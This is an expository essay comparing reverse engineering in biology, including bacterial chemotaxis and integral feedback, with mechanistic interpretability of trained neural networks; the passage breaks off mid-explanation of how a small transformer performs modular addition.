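# Reverse Engineering in Biology and in Neural Network Interpretability

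## What is reverse engineering, and why apply it to organisms and trained networks?

Reverse engineering means finding out how an existing system works by studying the system itself, without its design documents. Engineers do it to competitors' products, old machines whose drawings are lost, and software whose authors have moved on. Many biologists and cognitive scientists also describe their work as reverse engineering, as do many researchers who study artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence (AI). Organisms and trained networks never had design documents, because natural selection shaped the organisms and an automatic procedure set the numbers inside each network.

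### The engineer's definition

*On reverse engineering* (Rekoff, 1985) defines reverse engineering for hardware as developing a set of specifications for a complex system through an orderly examination of specimens of it. Rekoff assumed that the engineer wants to build a clone, which requires the most complete specifications possible. His method treats the system as a hierarchy. The engineer takes one item, identifies the elements immediately below it and how they connect, then repeats this for each element. With a radio, for example, the engineer would first identify the circuit boards and their connections, then the components and wiring of each board.

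Software engineers mostly had a different motive, which was to maintain programs that nobody had documented properly. Elliot Chikofsky and James Cross published a taxonomy of terms for them in 1990, and the IEEE-CS Technical Council on Software Engineering's *Reengineering & Reverse Engineering Terminology* reproduces its definitions. Forward engineering is the ordinary process of moving from an abstract design to a physical implementation. Reverse engineering starts from the finished system and aims to identify its components and their interrelationships, and to represent the system in another form or at a higher level of abstraction. A narrower term, design recovery, applies when the analyst adds domain knowledge and outside information to what can be learned from the system itself. By that definition, biologists who reason from evolution and AI researchers who reason from the training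 data are both doing design recovery.

Chikofsky and Cross's *Reverse Engineering and Design Recovery* defines the reverse engineering of software as a process that does not change the system. That part of the definition does not carry over to organisms and trained networks. Biologists and AI researchers constantly change the systems they study, disabling a part to see which behaviour suffers, although they do this to learn about the organism or network, not to improve it.

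### Two inferences under one name

In *Against Nature*, the psychologist Steven Pinker describes someone who finds a contraption of springs, hinges and levers in an antique store. The person can't make sense of it until told that it is a cherry pitter.

Someone might want to know how such a device works or what it is for. A cook who already knows that it removes pits may take it apart to see how, and might find a plunger that drives the pit through a hole and a spring that pulls the plunger back. The cook has reasoned from a known capacity to the mechanism behind it. The shopper in the antique store can see the plunger and the spring but wants to know what they are for, and so has to reason from a found structure to its function.

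Both inferences are called reverse engineering, and different fields tend to mean different ones. The philosopher Carlos Zednik, whom Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij quote in *Modern Alchemy*, uses the term for inferring mechanisms from prior descriptions of the behaviour they produce, which is the cook's inference. Pinker's own biological example is the opposite inference, in which William Harvey saw valves in the veins and deduced that they were there to make the blood circulate. Usage in AI is closer to Pinker's. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review by Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, reserves "reverse engineering" for work that first breaks a network into components and then looks for the role of each. It uses "concept-based interpretability" for work that begins with a concept and searches the network for a component to match it.

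In practice the two inferences depend on each other. Pinker concedes that reverse engineering requires some idea of what the device was meant to do, since the pitter might otherwise pass for a paperweight or a wrist exerciser. Some critics think it is hopeless to infer evolutionary history from structure. *Perverse Engineering*, a paper on the use of reverse engineering in evolutionary psychology, argues that the method cannot show whether selection favoured a trait or why. It mainly disputes the assumption that all traits selected for the same function will share some nontrivial properties. If they need not, an investigator cannot infer the function from the properties.

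### What the makers of a network know

A neural network consists of simple units, usually in layers, that pass numbers forward. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results (usually with a constant) and applies a fixed rule to the sum. One common rule replaces negative sums with zero. If a unit with weights 0.8 and −0.1 receives the numbers 0.5 and 2, the sum is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the unit passes on 0.2. That value is its activation for this input. If the next input brings 0.1 and 1, the sum is −0.02 and the activation is zero. The activations depend on the input, while the weights stay the same from one input to the next.

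Before training the weights are typically random and the output is useless. Training consists of a great many small corrections. The procedure runs the network on examples and computes a loss, a single number that measures how far the output fell short. In a language model, for instance, the loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. Calculus then yields, for each weight *w*, the slope of the loss *L* with respect to that weight, and the procedure moves the weight a little way downhill:

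new *w* = old *w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number that the developers choose. With a slope of 3 and a learning rate of 0.01, the weight drops by 0.03. The procedure, called gradient descent, repeats this for every weight, over batch after batch of examples.

The developers therefore know a good deal about the network's design and training. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, list what developers typically fix before training: the number of layers and of units in each, which units connect, the rule that each unit applies, the loss function, and the learning algorithm with its settings. These facts don't explain how the trained network does its job, which depends on millions or billions of weights that no person chose. The loss measures only the final output, so it doesn't assign a task to any intermediate unit. Sharkey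 and colleagues observe that developers need not understand the resulting mechanisms and almost never do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt the common description of neural networks as grown rather than built.

Even with a toy problem, researchers can know exactly what task a network performs without knowing how it performs it. In one case, they trained a small network on modular addition, which is arithmetic on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2 on a twelve-hour dial. They knew the right answer for every input, but the network came to use a method they recognised only afterwards. It was based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers using waves.

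In larger networks, the gap can have practical consequences. Kästner and Crook describe CLIP, an image model trained to predict which text accompanied which picture on the internet. Sticking a paper label reading "phone" on an apple could make CLIP classify the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this error. Researchers who examined the network's internals found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the error easy to explain and to predict in new cases. The example is a favourable one for reverse engineering, but it shows why people who worry about safety want more than good test results.

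### What selection leaves unrecorded

The case of organisms is broadly similar. Biologists know the general procedure: individuals vary, some variants leave more offspring, and over generations those variants make up more of the population. But biologists have no record of which effects of a trait led to more offspring, in which ancestors and in what surroundings. The genome can't replace that record because, although it contributes to building the body, it contains no description of what any part is for.

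Pinker gives an example of how much this missing information matters. Through the 1950s, many biologists worried about body parts that seem to do their owners no good. A worker bee's barbed stinger tears the bee apart when it dislodges, and mammary glands drain nutrients from the mother. The biologists understood the anatomy but were wrong about who benefits. These parts made sense once they asked how a trait affects the spread of the genes behind it, because the queen bee and the nursing young carry copies of those genes.

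Natural selection and training both act on the performance of the whole system without specifying what each part does. But developers write the loss function, and they can keep the training data and save copies of the weights during training. Biologists have no comparable record of an organism's ancestors.

### Function, mechanism and level

Asking what a part is for means asking about its function, which philosophers have defined in two ways. In 1975, Robert Cummins defined a part's function as what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. This is function as causal role, and it depends on which capacity one wants to explain. Larry Wright had offered a historical account in 1973, which Ruth Millikan and others later developed. On this account, a part's function is the effect that explains why the part is there. In biology, this is function as selected effect.

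The heart is the usual illustration. Pumping blood is its function in both senses, because it contributes to circulation and because ancestors whose hearts pumped well left more descendants. The thumping noise a heart makes has a causal role if the capacity in question is a doctor's ability to detect a faulty valve, but hearts don't exist because they thump. In *Sex and Death*, Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) similarly distinguish adaptive traits, which raise the relative fitness of their bearers, from traits that exist because of natural selection. A trait can be in either group without being in the other.

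Griffiths, in *In what sense does 'nothing make sense except in the light of evolution'?*, reports a standing dispute over whether physiologists need the historical sense at all. Some philosophers hold that selection history must frame even anatomy and molecular biology, at least implicitly, and others deny it. Harvey's example favours the second view, since he published his account of the circulation in 1628, more than two centuries before Darwin's *Origin of Species*. Defenders of the first view can fairly answer that some idea of what hearts are for already guided Harvey when he took circulation, rather than the thump, to be worth explaining.

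The historical sense has to be loosened somewhat to apply to networks, because gradient descent adjusts a single set of weights rather than selecting among rivals in a population. Still, one can say that training kept an effect because it lowered the loss. The historical and causal-role senses can then pick out different effects, as they do for the heart. The units in CLIP that respond to written words presumably lowered the loss because they helped match pictures with captions. They also have a causal role when the network mistakes a labelled apple for a phone, which nobody trained it to do.

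An account of how parts produce a behaviour describes a mechanism. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver published the standard definition in 2000. As Rabiza summarises it in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, a mechanism consists of entities and their activities, organised so that they produce the phenomenon from a starting condition to an end. In the cherry pitter, the entities are the lever, the plunger and the spring. The activities are pressing, piercing and recoiling, and the process runs from a cherry in the cup to a pit on the table. The organisation matters because the same parts arranged differently would not pit cherries. To find a mechanism, investigators break the system down into both physical parts and sub-tasks, then try to establish which parts carry out which sub-tasks. They stop at whatever level their discipline treats as unproblematic, so a kitchenware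 designer does not need to explain the properties of steel.

To study systems that process information, many researchers use the three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr's book *Vision* (1982). Marr illustrated them with a cash register. At the computational level, one asks what the device does and why that is the right thing to do. A cash register adds, which is appropriate because addition matches how prices ought to combine: buying nothing costs nothing, and the order of the goods doesn't affect the total. At the algorithmic level, one asks how the device represents its inputs and outputs and what steps it takes to get from one to the other. It might, for instance, use decimal digits and add them from right to left, carrying as needed. At the implementation level, one asks what physically carries out those steps, such as toothed wheels or transistors. The levels constrain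 one another only loosely, since wheels and transistors can run the same algorithm and different algorithms can compute the same sum. Although McClamrock found the division promising but also misleading in *Marr's Three Levels* (1991), it remains common.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the levels to networks. They take the implementation level to be the multiplication of large tables of numbers and the hardware that performs it. They write that we know essentially all there is to know formally about this level. The open questions are at the algorithmic and computational levels. Researchers are in a similar position to someone who has watched every wheel of a cash register turn but has never heard of addition.

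### The view at issue

Kästner and Crook argue that once AI systems become complex enough, researchers do best to investigate them as they would biological organisms and not merely as technical artefacts. That means using strategies from the life sciences, such as breaking a system down by function, locating the functions in parts and manipulating those parts experimentally. According to Miłkowski's *Reverse Engineering in Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett had earlier defended the claim that biology is engineering by pointing to methods of investigation that closely resemble the reverse engineering of artefacts. Together, the two positions imply that organisms and trained networks call for the same kind of reasoning, from what a system does back to the mechanism that does it.

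Guest and colleagues fundamentally reject this, arguing that reverse engineering cannot make sense of things that nobody engineered. They add that it is not a single method, because copying a substance and copying a computer are different tasks. Europeans spent centuries trying to reproduce Chinese porcelain, and any recipe would do if the product had the same relevant properties. One success, bone china, used a different recipe that included ash from cattle bones. So a close match in properties does not show that two things came about in the same way. Guest and colleagues accuse neuroscientists of forgetting this when they treat correlations between brains and artificial networks as evidence of what the two have in common.

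That warning about correlations is sound. The claim about things nobody engineered is weaker, at least under the software engineering definition, which requires components, interrelationships and a more abstract description but no designer. An organism has components whether or not anyone planned them, but no definition can settle whether a person can pick them out and describe them separately.

This view can be tested by asking two questions. The first is whether the methods find the right account of a system when that account is already known independently. Brains don't allow this check, so neuroscientists have tried their methods on a microprocessor, whose workings its engineers fully understand. The second is whether full access matters. Researchers can read every weight and activation in a trained network, change any of them, and rerun the system exactly. Sharkey and colleagues consider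 this degree of access and control impossible in biological systems and see it as an immense scientific opportunity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the observations are exact and the experiments perfectly repeatable, but report that understanding remains elusive.

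## How do biologists work backward from function to mechanism?

Biologists usually start from something an organism can do and look for the parts that do it. In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described how this search tends to go, using cases from biochemistry, genetics and neuroscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* credits them with a model of scientific discovery grounded in reverse engineering methods. The main methods are breaking a system into components, which they call decomposition, and assigning tasks to those components, which they call localization.

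### From a capacity to its parts

Researchers first have to specify the capacity they want to explain and decide which system is responsible for it. For fermentation, the capacity was turning sugar into alcohol, and nineteenth-century scientists disagreed about whether this required living yeast cells. In 1897 Eduard Buchner found that juice pressed from yeast could ferment sugar without any living cells. He attributed this to a single enzyme, which he called zymase.

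Bechtel and Richardson call this kind of answer direct localization, because it assigns the whole capacity to one part. It is often a reasonable first guess, but it is also often wrong. Over the following decades, biochemists broke fermentation down into about a dozen chemical steps and found a different enzyme for each. This is complex localization, in which several parts each perform a sub-task.

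Investigators intervene on the parts to check what each one does. Biochemists, for example, poisoned one enzyme at a time and looked at which substance accumulated because the next step could not use it. Finally, investigators reassemble the parts, in a test tube or a mathematical model, and see whether the parts together produce the original capacity in the right amount and at the right speed. If they don't, something is missing or misplaced. Sometimes investigators find that they described the capacity badly and have to describe it again, which Bechtel and Richardson call reconstituting the phenomena.

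Bechtel and Richardson present decomposition and localization as fallible rules of thumb, because both assume, sometimes wrongly, that nature consists of fairly separate parts arranged in a hierarchy. Silberstein and Chemero argue in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* that some explanations in systems neuroscience already use neither. But biologists can't know in advance whether a system divides into separate parts, so they generally try to decompose it and see whether that works.

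### How a bacterium follows a chemical

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims toward higher concentrations of certain chemicals, called attractants. Biologists understand this behaviour, called chemotaxis, better than almost any other. According to Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, a chapter from a Caltech course, a cell swims forward for about a second, then tumbles for about a tenth of a second and sets off in a random new direction. It compares the current concentration with that of the recent past, because it is too small to compare concentrations at two points along its body. It tumbles less often while the concentration is rising, so it swims for longer when heading toward more attractant.

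This only works if the overall level of attractant has no lasting effect on how often the cell tumbles. If a high but steady concentration suppressed tumbling for good, the cell could not respond to a further rise. A sudden increase almost stops the tumbling, but over the next few minutes the tumbling frequency climbs back to its original value, even though the extra attractant is still there. This is called exact adaptation, and *E. coli* adapts this way over a range of concentrations spanning five orders of magnitude.

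By the 1990s biologists knew the main parts. Receptors in the cell's membrane form complexes with an enzyme called CheA. When a complex is active, it attaches phosphate groups to a small protein, CheY, which travels to the motors of the cell's flagella and makes the cell tumble. Attractant makes the complexes less active, so the cell tumbles less. More slowly, the enzyme CheR attaches small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, and another enzyme, CheB, removes them. Receptors with more methyl groups are more active, so a rise in methylation can offset the effect of the attractant.

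That decomposition explains why tumbling recovers, but not why it recovers to exactly the old level. Exact recovery requires methylation to rise by just the right amount, whatever the old and new concentrations are.

### Barkai and Leibler's model

Several earlier models produced exact adaptation only when reaction rates and protein concentrations were fine-tuned to particular values. In such a model, a cell with somewhat too much of one enzyme would adapt only partially. In *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, Barkai and Leibler (1997) asked how sensitive such networks are to these values and proposed one that did not need fine-tuning.

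Two assumptions matter most. The first is that CheR always works at full capacity, so it adds methyl groups at a constant rate. This is plausible because, as Biocircuits reports, *E. coli* has only about one CheR molecule for every twenty receptor complexes. The second is that CheB removes methyl groups only from active receptors.

In a simplified version with one methyl group per receptor, let *M* be the number of methylated receptors and *A* the number of those that are active. (Unmethylated receptors count as inactive.) Then

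d*M*/d*t* = *r* − *b* × *A* / (*K* + *A*)

Here *r* is the constant rate at which CheR adds methyl groups, *b* is the fastest rate at which CheB can remove them, and *K* is the number of active receptors at which CheB works at half that rate. At the steady state *M* stops changing, so the two terms on the right are equal. Solving for *A* gives

*A* = *r* × *K* / (*b* − *r*)

as long as *b* is larger than *r*. The concentration of attractant does not appear in this formula. It affects what fraction of the methylated receptors are active at any moment, but it has no effect on the number of active receptors at which adding and removing balance. Since the tumbling frequency depends on *A*, it also has to return to its old value.

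Suppose that *r* = 1, *b* = 3 and *K* = 10, in arbitrary units. The steady value of *A* is then 5. If half of the methylated receptors are active, *M* must be 10. When attractant arrives and cuts the active fraction to a quarter, *A* immediately drops to 2.5 and the cell tumbles less. CheB then removes methyl groups at a rate of 3 × 2.5/12.5 = 0.6, while CheR still adds them at a rate of 1. Methylation therefore rises until *M* reaches 20, when a quarter of the methylated receptors is 5 and *A* is back at its steady value. The tumbling frequency has then returned to its original level, even though the attractant is still present.

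If CheB also removed methyl groups from inactive receptors, the equation would need another removal term that depended on the number of inactive methylated receptors. Attractant changes that number, so it would also change the steady state. One could choose enzyme concentrations that gave the same *A* before and after one particular change in attractant, but those concentrations would not work for a different change.

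Real receptors have several places for methyl groups, and Barkai and Leibler could not solve the fuller model by hand. Instead, they used a computer to change all its rate constants at random, thousands of times, and checked how closely each altered network adapted. They measured a network's total variation from the original by multiplying the factors by which its constants had changed, so doubling one constant and halving another counts as a fourfold variation. Many networks still adapted almost exactly when the total variation reached four or five orders of magnitude, but the time they took to adapt varied a great deal.

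### The test in living cells

The model therefore predicted that changing the amounts of the proteins would alter how quickly a cell adapts and how often it tumbles, but not how precisely it adapts. The fine-tuned models predicted that adaptation would also become less precise. Alon, Surette and colleagues tested this in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis* (1999) by deleting the gene for CheR and giving the cells a replacement whose output they could control. Cells with no CheR did not tumble.

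The experimenters varied CheR from about 0.4 to about 50 times the normal amount. They exposed the cells to a large dose of aspartate, an attractant, and filmed their swimming. They measured the precision of adaptation by dividing the steady tumbling frequency of unstimulated cells by that of cells that had adapted to the aspartate. A ratio of 1 means exact adaptation, and normal cells had a ratio of 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

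As CheR increased from 0.4 to 6 times its normal amount, the adaptation time fell from 23 minutes to about one minute, and the steady tumbling frequency rose about threefold. The precision of adaptation stayed the same to within experimental error. "Exact" is a loose description here, because the precision values in Biocircuits, read off the published graph for individual CheR levels, scatter between about 0.8 and 1.2, but they vary far less than the adaptation time, which changed about twentyfold. Alon and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed the amounts of other proteins in the network.

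Another experiment showed that exact adaptation does not depend on a feedback loop that many biologists had thought produced it. In this loop, CheA also attaches phosphate groups to CheB, which makes CheB remove methyl groups faster, so an active receptor would in effect reduce its own methylation. Alon and colleagues broke the loop by giving cells a shortened CheB that lacks the section where the phosphate attaches, and the cells still adapted exactly. The loop may matter for something else.

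### What control engineers recognised

Yi, Huang and colleagues showed in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (2000) that any network with the structure of Barkai and Leibler's model uses integral feedback, a standard engineering method for keeping a machine's output at a set value.

A negative feedback controller measures how far an output is from its target and corrects it. The correction can depend on the present size of the error, on the error accumulated over time, or on how fast the error is changing (Quanta Magazine, 2019). Only the second kind, called integral feedback, removes the error completely. For example, suppose a heater's power is proportional to how far the room is below 20 degrees. With a window open, the room needs continuous heat to stay at 20, but the heater produces none at that temperature, so the room settles below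 20. If the power depends on the accumulated shortfall instead, it keeps rising while the room is too cold and can stay high after the room reaches 20.

In the bacterium, methylation does what the heater's power does. Adding up the changes in *M* over time gives

*M*(*t*) = *M*(0) + ∫ [*r* − *b* × *A* / (*K* + *A*)] d*t*

with the integral running from time 0 to *t*. The expression in brackets is positive when too few receptors are active, negative when too many are, and zero when the number is right. The methylation level is therefore a running total of the cell's past errors.

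Yi and colleagues also argued for the converse, that a system needs some form of integral feedback to adapt perfectly and robustly. The reason is roughly that a cell adapted to a lot of attractant tumbles as often as one adapted to a little, but something inside it must be different to offset the larger stimulus. That internal quantity must be able to rest at many different values while the output is on target, and it must change whenever the output is off target, which amounts to accumulating the error. Xiao and Doyle give the general result from control theory, known as the internal model principle, that a system adapts perfectly if and only if it contains an integral control variable.

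Biologists therefore know what to look for when they find another system that adapts. It should contain a quantity whose rate of change depends only on the output's error. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level* describes how a cell can usually arrange this. The output controls how fast a certain molecule is made, while an enzyme already working at full capacity destroys the molecule at a constant rate. *E. coli* does the reverse, adding methyl groups at a constant rate while the output controls their removal.

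Barkai and Leibler had developed their model, and Alon and colleagues had tested it, before Yi and colleagues published its connection with integral feedback, so the engineering concept did not produce the original discovery. The connection explained why the model worked and gave a reason to expect the same structure elsewhere. In 2009 Alexander van Oudenaarden's group combined experiments with control theory to study how yeast cells recover their internal pressure after the saltiness of their surroundings changes, and inferred integral feedback there too. Rutherford accepts that inference in *Glycerol is the actuator of integral feedback control in yeast osmotic stress*, but argues that the group assigned the integrator to the wrong part of the cell. Control theory can show that an integrator must exist without identifying the molecules that make it up, so biologists still have to find them.

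The inference also depends on how exact the adaptation is. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare in cells and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough for them. A cell that adapts only near-perfectly does not have to contain a true integrator. *Transient dynamic phenotypes as criteria for model discrimination* points out that some systems adapt through an incoherent feed-forward loop, in which the stimulus affects the output by two opposing routes. So observing that a cell adapts is not enough to infer integral feedback. The case for integral feedback in *E. coli* is strong because experimenters changed the protein levels and adaptation remained precise.

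In *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) note that integral feedback explains why the cell's activity returns to its resting level, but not how other settings, such as the speed of adaptation, affect how well a moving cell navigates. Most bacteria also have several versions of these proteins and more complicated pathways than *E. coli*, according to Hamadeh, Roberts and colleagues (2011) in *Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network*.

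### Dennett's claim about biology

A few years before the work on chemotaxis, Daniel Dennett (1994) made a much larger claim in *Cognitive Science as Reverse Engineering*. He wrote that biology simply is the reverse engineering of natural systems, and that this distinguishes it from the physical sciences. Hunt (2001), in *Dennett*, a student's commentary on the paper, asked why chemistry would not count as well. Dennett's view suggests that it doesn't count because chemists don't ask what a molecule is for unless it is part of a living thing or an artefact.

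Dennett modeled reverse engineering on a company that buys a competitor's product and takes it apart. When Raytheon's engineers examine a General Electric device, they ask why the wires are so heavy or why there is a second layer of insulation. They assume General Electric had a reason for each choice. Miłkowski (2004), in *Filozofia jako inżynieria odwrotna*, finds the same view in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). Levin and Dennett (2020), in *How to understand cells, tissues and organisms as agents with agendas*, extend it by encouraging biologists to treat even cells as agents with goals where that leads to good hypotheses.

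Dennett thought that organisms are much harder to reverse engineer than artefacts. Human engineers try to give each subsystem a single function and to insulate it from the others, because they can't foresee every side effect. Natural selection works without foresight, so it doesn't avoid side effects, and it preserves the few that turn out to be useful. As a result, many parts of organisms have more than one function. CheA, which acts on both CheY and CheB, is a small example. Dennett recommended supplementing the usual method with computer simulations that start from many simple parts and show what they do together.

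The chemotaxis work partly fits this picture. Most of it concerned function as causal role, meaning what CheR and CheB contribute to adaptation. The researchers could work that out without knowing the design considerations or their evolutionary equivalent. Those became relevant only when Alon and colleagues asked why precision in particular was so well protected. They were tempted to answer that selection had protected it because the cell depends on it.

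### Traits that are not for anything

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin had warned against this kind of temptation in a 1979 paper. Their title refers to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces left where arches meet beneath a dome. These spaces are a by-product of putting a dome on arches, but the mosaics fit them so well that a visitor might think the architect wanted them for the mosaics. Organisms may likewise have features that are by-products, accidents or leftovers from earlier ancestors. A biologist who assumes that every feature has a purpose can usually invent one. Boudry and Pigliucci (2013), in *The mismeasure of machine*, endorse the warning and add that the problem is worse for organisms than for artefacts. Human designers are expected to follow sensible engineering standards, which helps an investigator make sense of the parts, but nothing guarantees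 that every part of an organism will make sense.

Dennett replied that good reverse engineers already allow for this. People who take machines apart know about historical accidents and makeshift repairs, so he saw no reason why the same techniques should fail on organisms. He also pointed to thousands of successful applications in biology. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* he disputed the architectural example as well, arguing that the builders of St Mark's could have filled those spaces in other ways and chose this one because it suited the mosaics.

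The reply shows that reverse engineering doesn't require every part to have a purpose. But Boudry and Pigliucci quote Dennett's admission that investigators who can't assume a good rationale for what they observe "can't even begin their analysis." The two statements are compatible if the assumption is only a starting point. Elliott Sober, whom they also cite, defends models of the optimal organism on these grounds. Even a false model can be useful, because the differences between it and the organism may reveal a constraint or trade-off the biologist had missed.

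Biologists need some way of finding out that a feature has no purpose, and in chemotaxis they have one. A normal cell tumbles about 0.4 times a second, but strains that adapt normally and tumble more or less often navigate about as well. Without this result, someone might have worked out a reason why 0.4 was the best frequency. Mutants that adapt only partially navigate badly, even when their steady tumbling frequency is close to normal. Alon and colleagues could therefore conclude that the precision of adaptation matters and the exact tumbling frequency doesn't. Such experiments show what helps bacteria now, in a laboratory. They are weaker evidence about what selection favoured in the past, which was Gould and Lewontin's main concern.

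### Doubts about engineering ideas in biology

Some philosophers think the comparison between organisms and machines is itself a problem. Nicholson (2014) calls the machine an inadequate metaphor for living systems because organisms and machines differ fundamentally. Boudry and Pigliucci accept that engineering comparisons are useful for suggesting hypotheses, but describe several ways in which they mislead.

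Evolution modifies existing structures and can't start from scratch. In the giraffe, a nerve to the larynx runs down the neck, loops around the aorta and comes back up, a detour of about fifteen feet. An engineer would have chosen a more direct route, so an investigator who assumes efficient design will look for the nerve in the wrong place.

Boudry and Pigliucci's example of catching a ball is more troubling for anyone who infers a mechanism from a capacity. Richard Dawkins wrote in 1976 that a man who catches a ball behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations, and that something functionally equivalent must be going on subconsciously. Experiments point to a much simpler method. The catcher watches the ball and adjusts his running speed to keep the angle of his gaze constant, which brings him to the ball in time to catch it. Baseball players are poor at predicting where a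 ball will land if they have to stand still. Dawkins described the capacity correctly, but his description suggested a far more sophisticated mechanism than the real one. An investigator might have missed this without testing the players both running and standing still.

Boudry and Pigliucci's broadest claim is that the comparison between organisms and machines fails at the molecular level, where one gene can affect many traits, many genes can affect one trait, and the parts overlap in what they do. They are writing mainly about synthetic biologists, who want to design new organisms from standard parts, and the warning is well placed there. But it goes too far as a claim about understanding organisms, because the engineering concept of integral feedback explained chemotaxis, a molecular system, very well. That concept is abstract. It describes how quantities depend on one another and does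 not imply that a cell has a blueprint or a neat set of separate modules.

In *Can biological complexity be reverse engineered?* (2015), the philosopher Sara Green treats the difficulty as one of underdetermination. Different arrangements of parts can give an organism the same capacity, one arrangement can support several capacities, and the relations between arrangements and capacities change over time. In chemotaxis, for example, researchers have constructed larger networks that respond to attractant just as Barkai and Leibler's does. Green still defends reverse engineering and objects to critics who equate it with a naive belief that the parts explain everything.

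Boudry and Pigliucci extend their doubts to artificial neural networks. They write that researchers who examine a trained network often cannot reconstruct its logic, because the network has no transparent logic and was shaped by trial and error that depends on a random starting point. The small network that learned modular addition is one exception, since researchers eventually recognised its method.

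## How do interpretability researchers work backward from behaviour to mechanism?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often compare their work to decompiling software and to doing biology. The two comparisons suggest different ideas about what to look for inside a network and how complete an explanation can be.

### The network as a compiled program

Programmers write software in a language that people can read, with names such as "price" and "total" for the quantities involved. A compiler translates this into binary instructions for a machine and usually discards the names. Anyone who has only the binary must then work out what the program does and what each quantity stands for. Chris Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a trained network to such a binary. Olah works at Anthropic, the company that makes the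 Claude language models, and he proposes these correspondences:

| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary instructions | Weights |
| Processor or virtual machine that runs them | Architecture |
| Memory while the program runs | Activations |
| Variable | Feature (a unit or a direction) |

A virtual machine is software that runs another program's instructions. A direction is a pattern of activity across many units, so a feature doesn't need its own unit.

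Olah uses the comparison with software to explain how anyone could understand a large network. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible versions, so nobody can check what a network does with each one. Programmers have the same problem with ordinary software, but they can read the code, which is a finite description of what the program does with every input. A network's weights are also a finite description, but each weight only describes how one activation affects another. Researchers can't interpret it until they know what those activations represent, just as a line such as *y* = *x* + 5 means very little to someone who doesn't know what *x* and *y* stand for.

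Olah thinks finding the variables is arguably the field's central task, ahead of finding separate modules. He argues that a program written as one giant function might be hard to follow, but a program whose memory did not divide into meaningful variables would be far worse.

On this view, a full explanation should be possible, but researchers should expect it to take at least as much work as reverse engineering a large, complicated program. One obvious weakness of the comparison is that programmers put variables into compiled programs, but nobody put them into a trained network. Olah acknowledges that he is assuming networks can be understood in terms of separate features, which researchers still have to test.

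### The network as an organism

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) compared new tools for visualising networks to the microscope. They modelled their argument on three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of them, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues offered three speculative claims of their own: that features are the basic units of networks, that weights connect features into circuits that people can understand, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

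In InceptionV1, a network that recognises objects in photographs, researchers found units that seemed to detect curves, each in a particular orientation. To check this, they borrowed methods from the neuroscience of vision. They looked at which photographs activated a unit most, tested it with artificial curves, and rotated images to see whether the activity passed from one unit to the next. They also examined the weights and found that each curve detector receives input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The positive weights between them are laid out in a curve, so the later unit is, in effect, activated by short pieces of curve at the points where the full curve should run.

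Finally, the researchers set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their account of how it worked, and the result behaved much like the original. Biochemists do something similar when they reassemble a pathway in a test tube. The match is good evidence that the account is roughly right, though the researchers could not rule out that the detector also responds to some rare second stimulus, and they did not understand the role of many of the smaller weights.

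Olah listed more parallels in a 2021 note, *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, which he called speculative and non-rigorous. One unit in a network can respond to several unrelated things, much as one gene can have several unrelated effects. Separately trained networks often develop the same features, much as bats and dolphins evolved echolocation separately. Olah pointed out that this second parallel is loose, because echolocation is an ability while a feature is internal, and that two species arriving at the same chemical would be a closer match. He also noted that biologists' methods for finding recurring wiring patterns in gene networks assume that each gene connects to few others, which is not normally true of the units in a neural network.

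The biological comparison leads researchers to expect parts that each have several roles, and a long period of description before any general theory. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) adopt the comparison for that reason in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They argue that training, like evolution, is a simple process that produces intricate mechanisms. They hope that features will be the building blocks of networks, as cells are of organisms, but they warn that features, unlike cells, are not well defined. They present their findings as case studies showing that certain mechanisms exist, and don't claim to explain the whole system.

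Which comparison fits better seems to depend largely on the size of the network.

### Decompiling a small network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, came close to decompiling the whole of the small network that learned modular addition. The network took two numbers from 0 to 112 and had to give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so the right answer for 100 and 50 was 37.

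The network was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind most language models. A transformer first turns each input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Attention then moves information between positions in the input, and a layer of ordinary units, 512 in this case, processes the result. Finally, the network scores every possible answer and outputs the one with the highest score.

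Nanda and colleagues found that the network treats numbers as positions on a circle, like hours on a clock. The embedding represents a number *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), which together fix a point on the circle. Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k* is the frequency. Adding one to *a* moves the point *k*/113 of the way round. To add two numbers, the network combines their positions using two identities from school trigonometry:

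cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) × cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) × sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) × cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) × sin(*wb*)

It then scores each possible answer *c* by how close it is to the resulting position:

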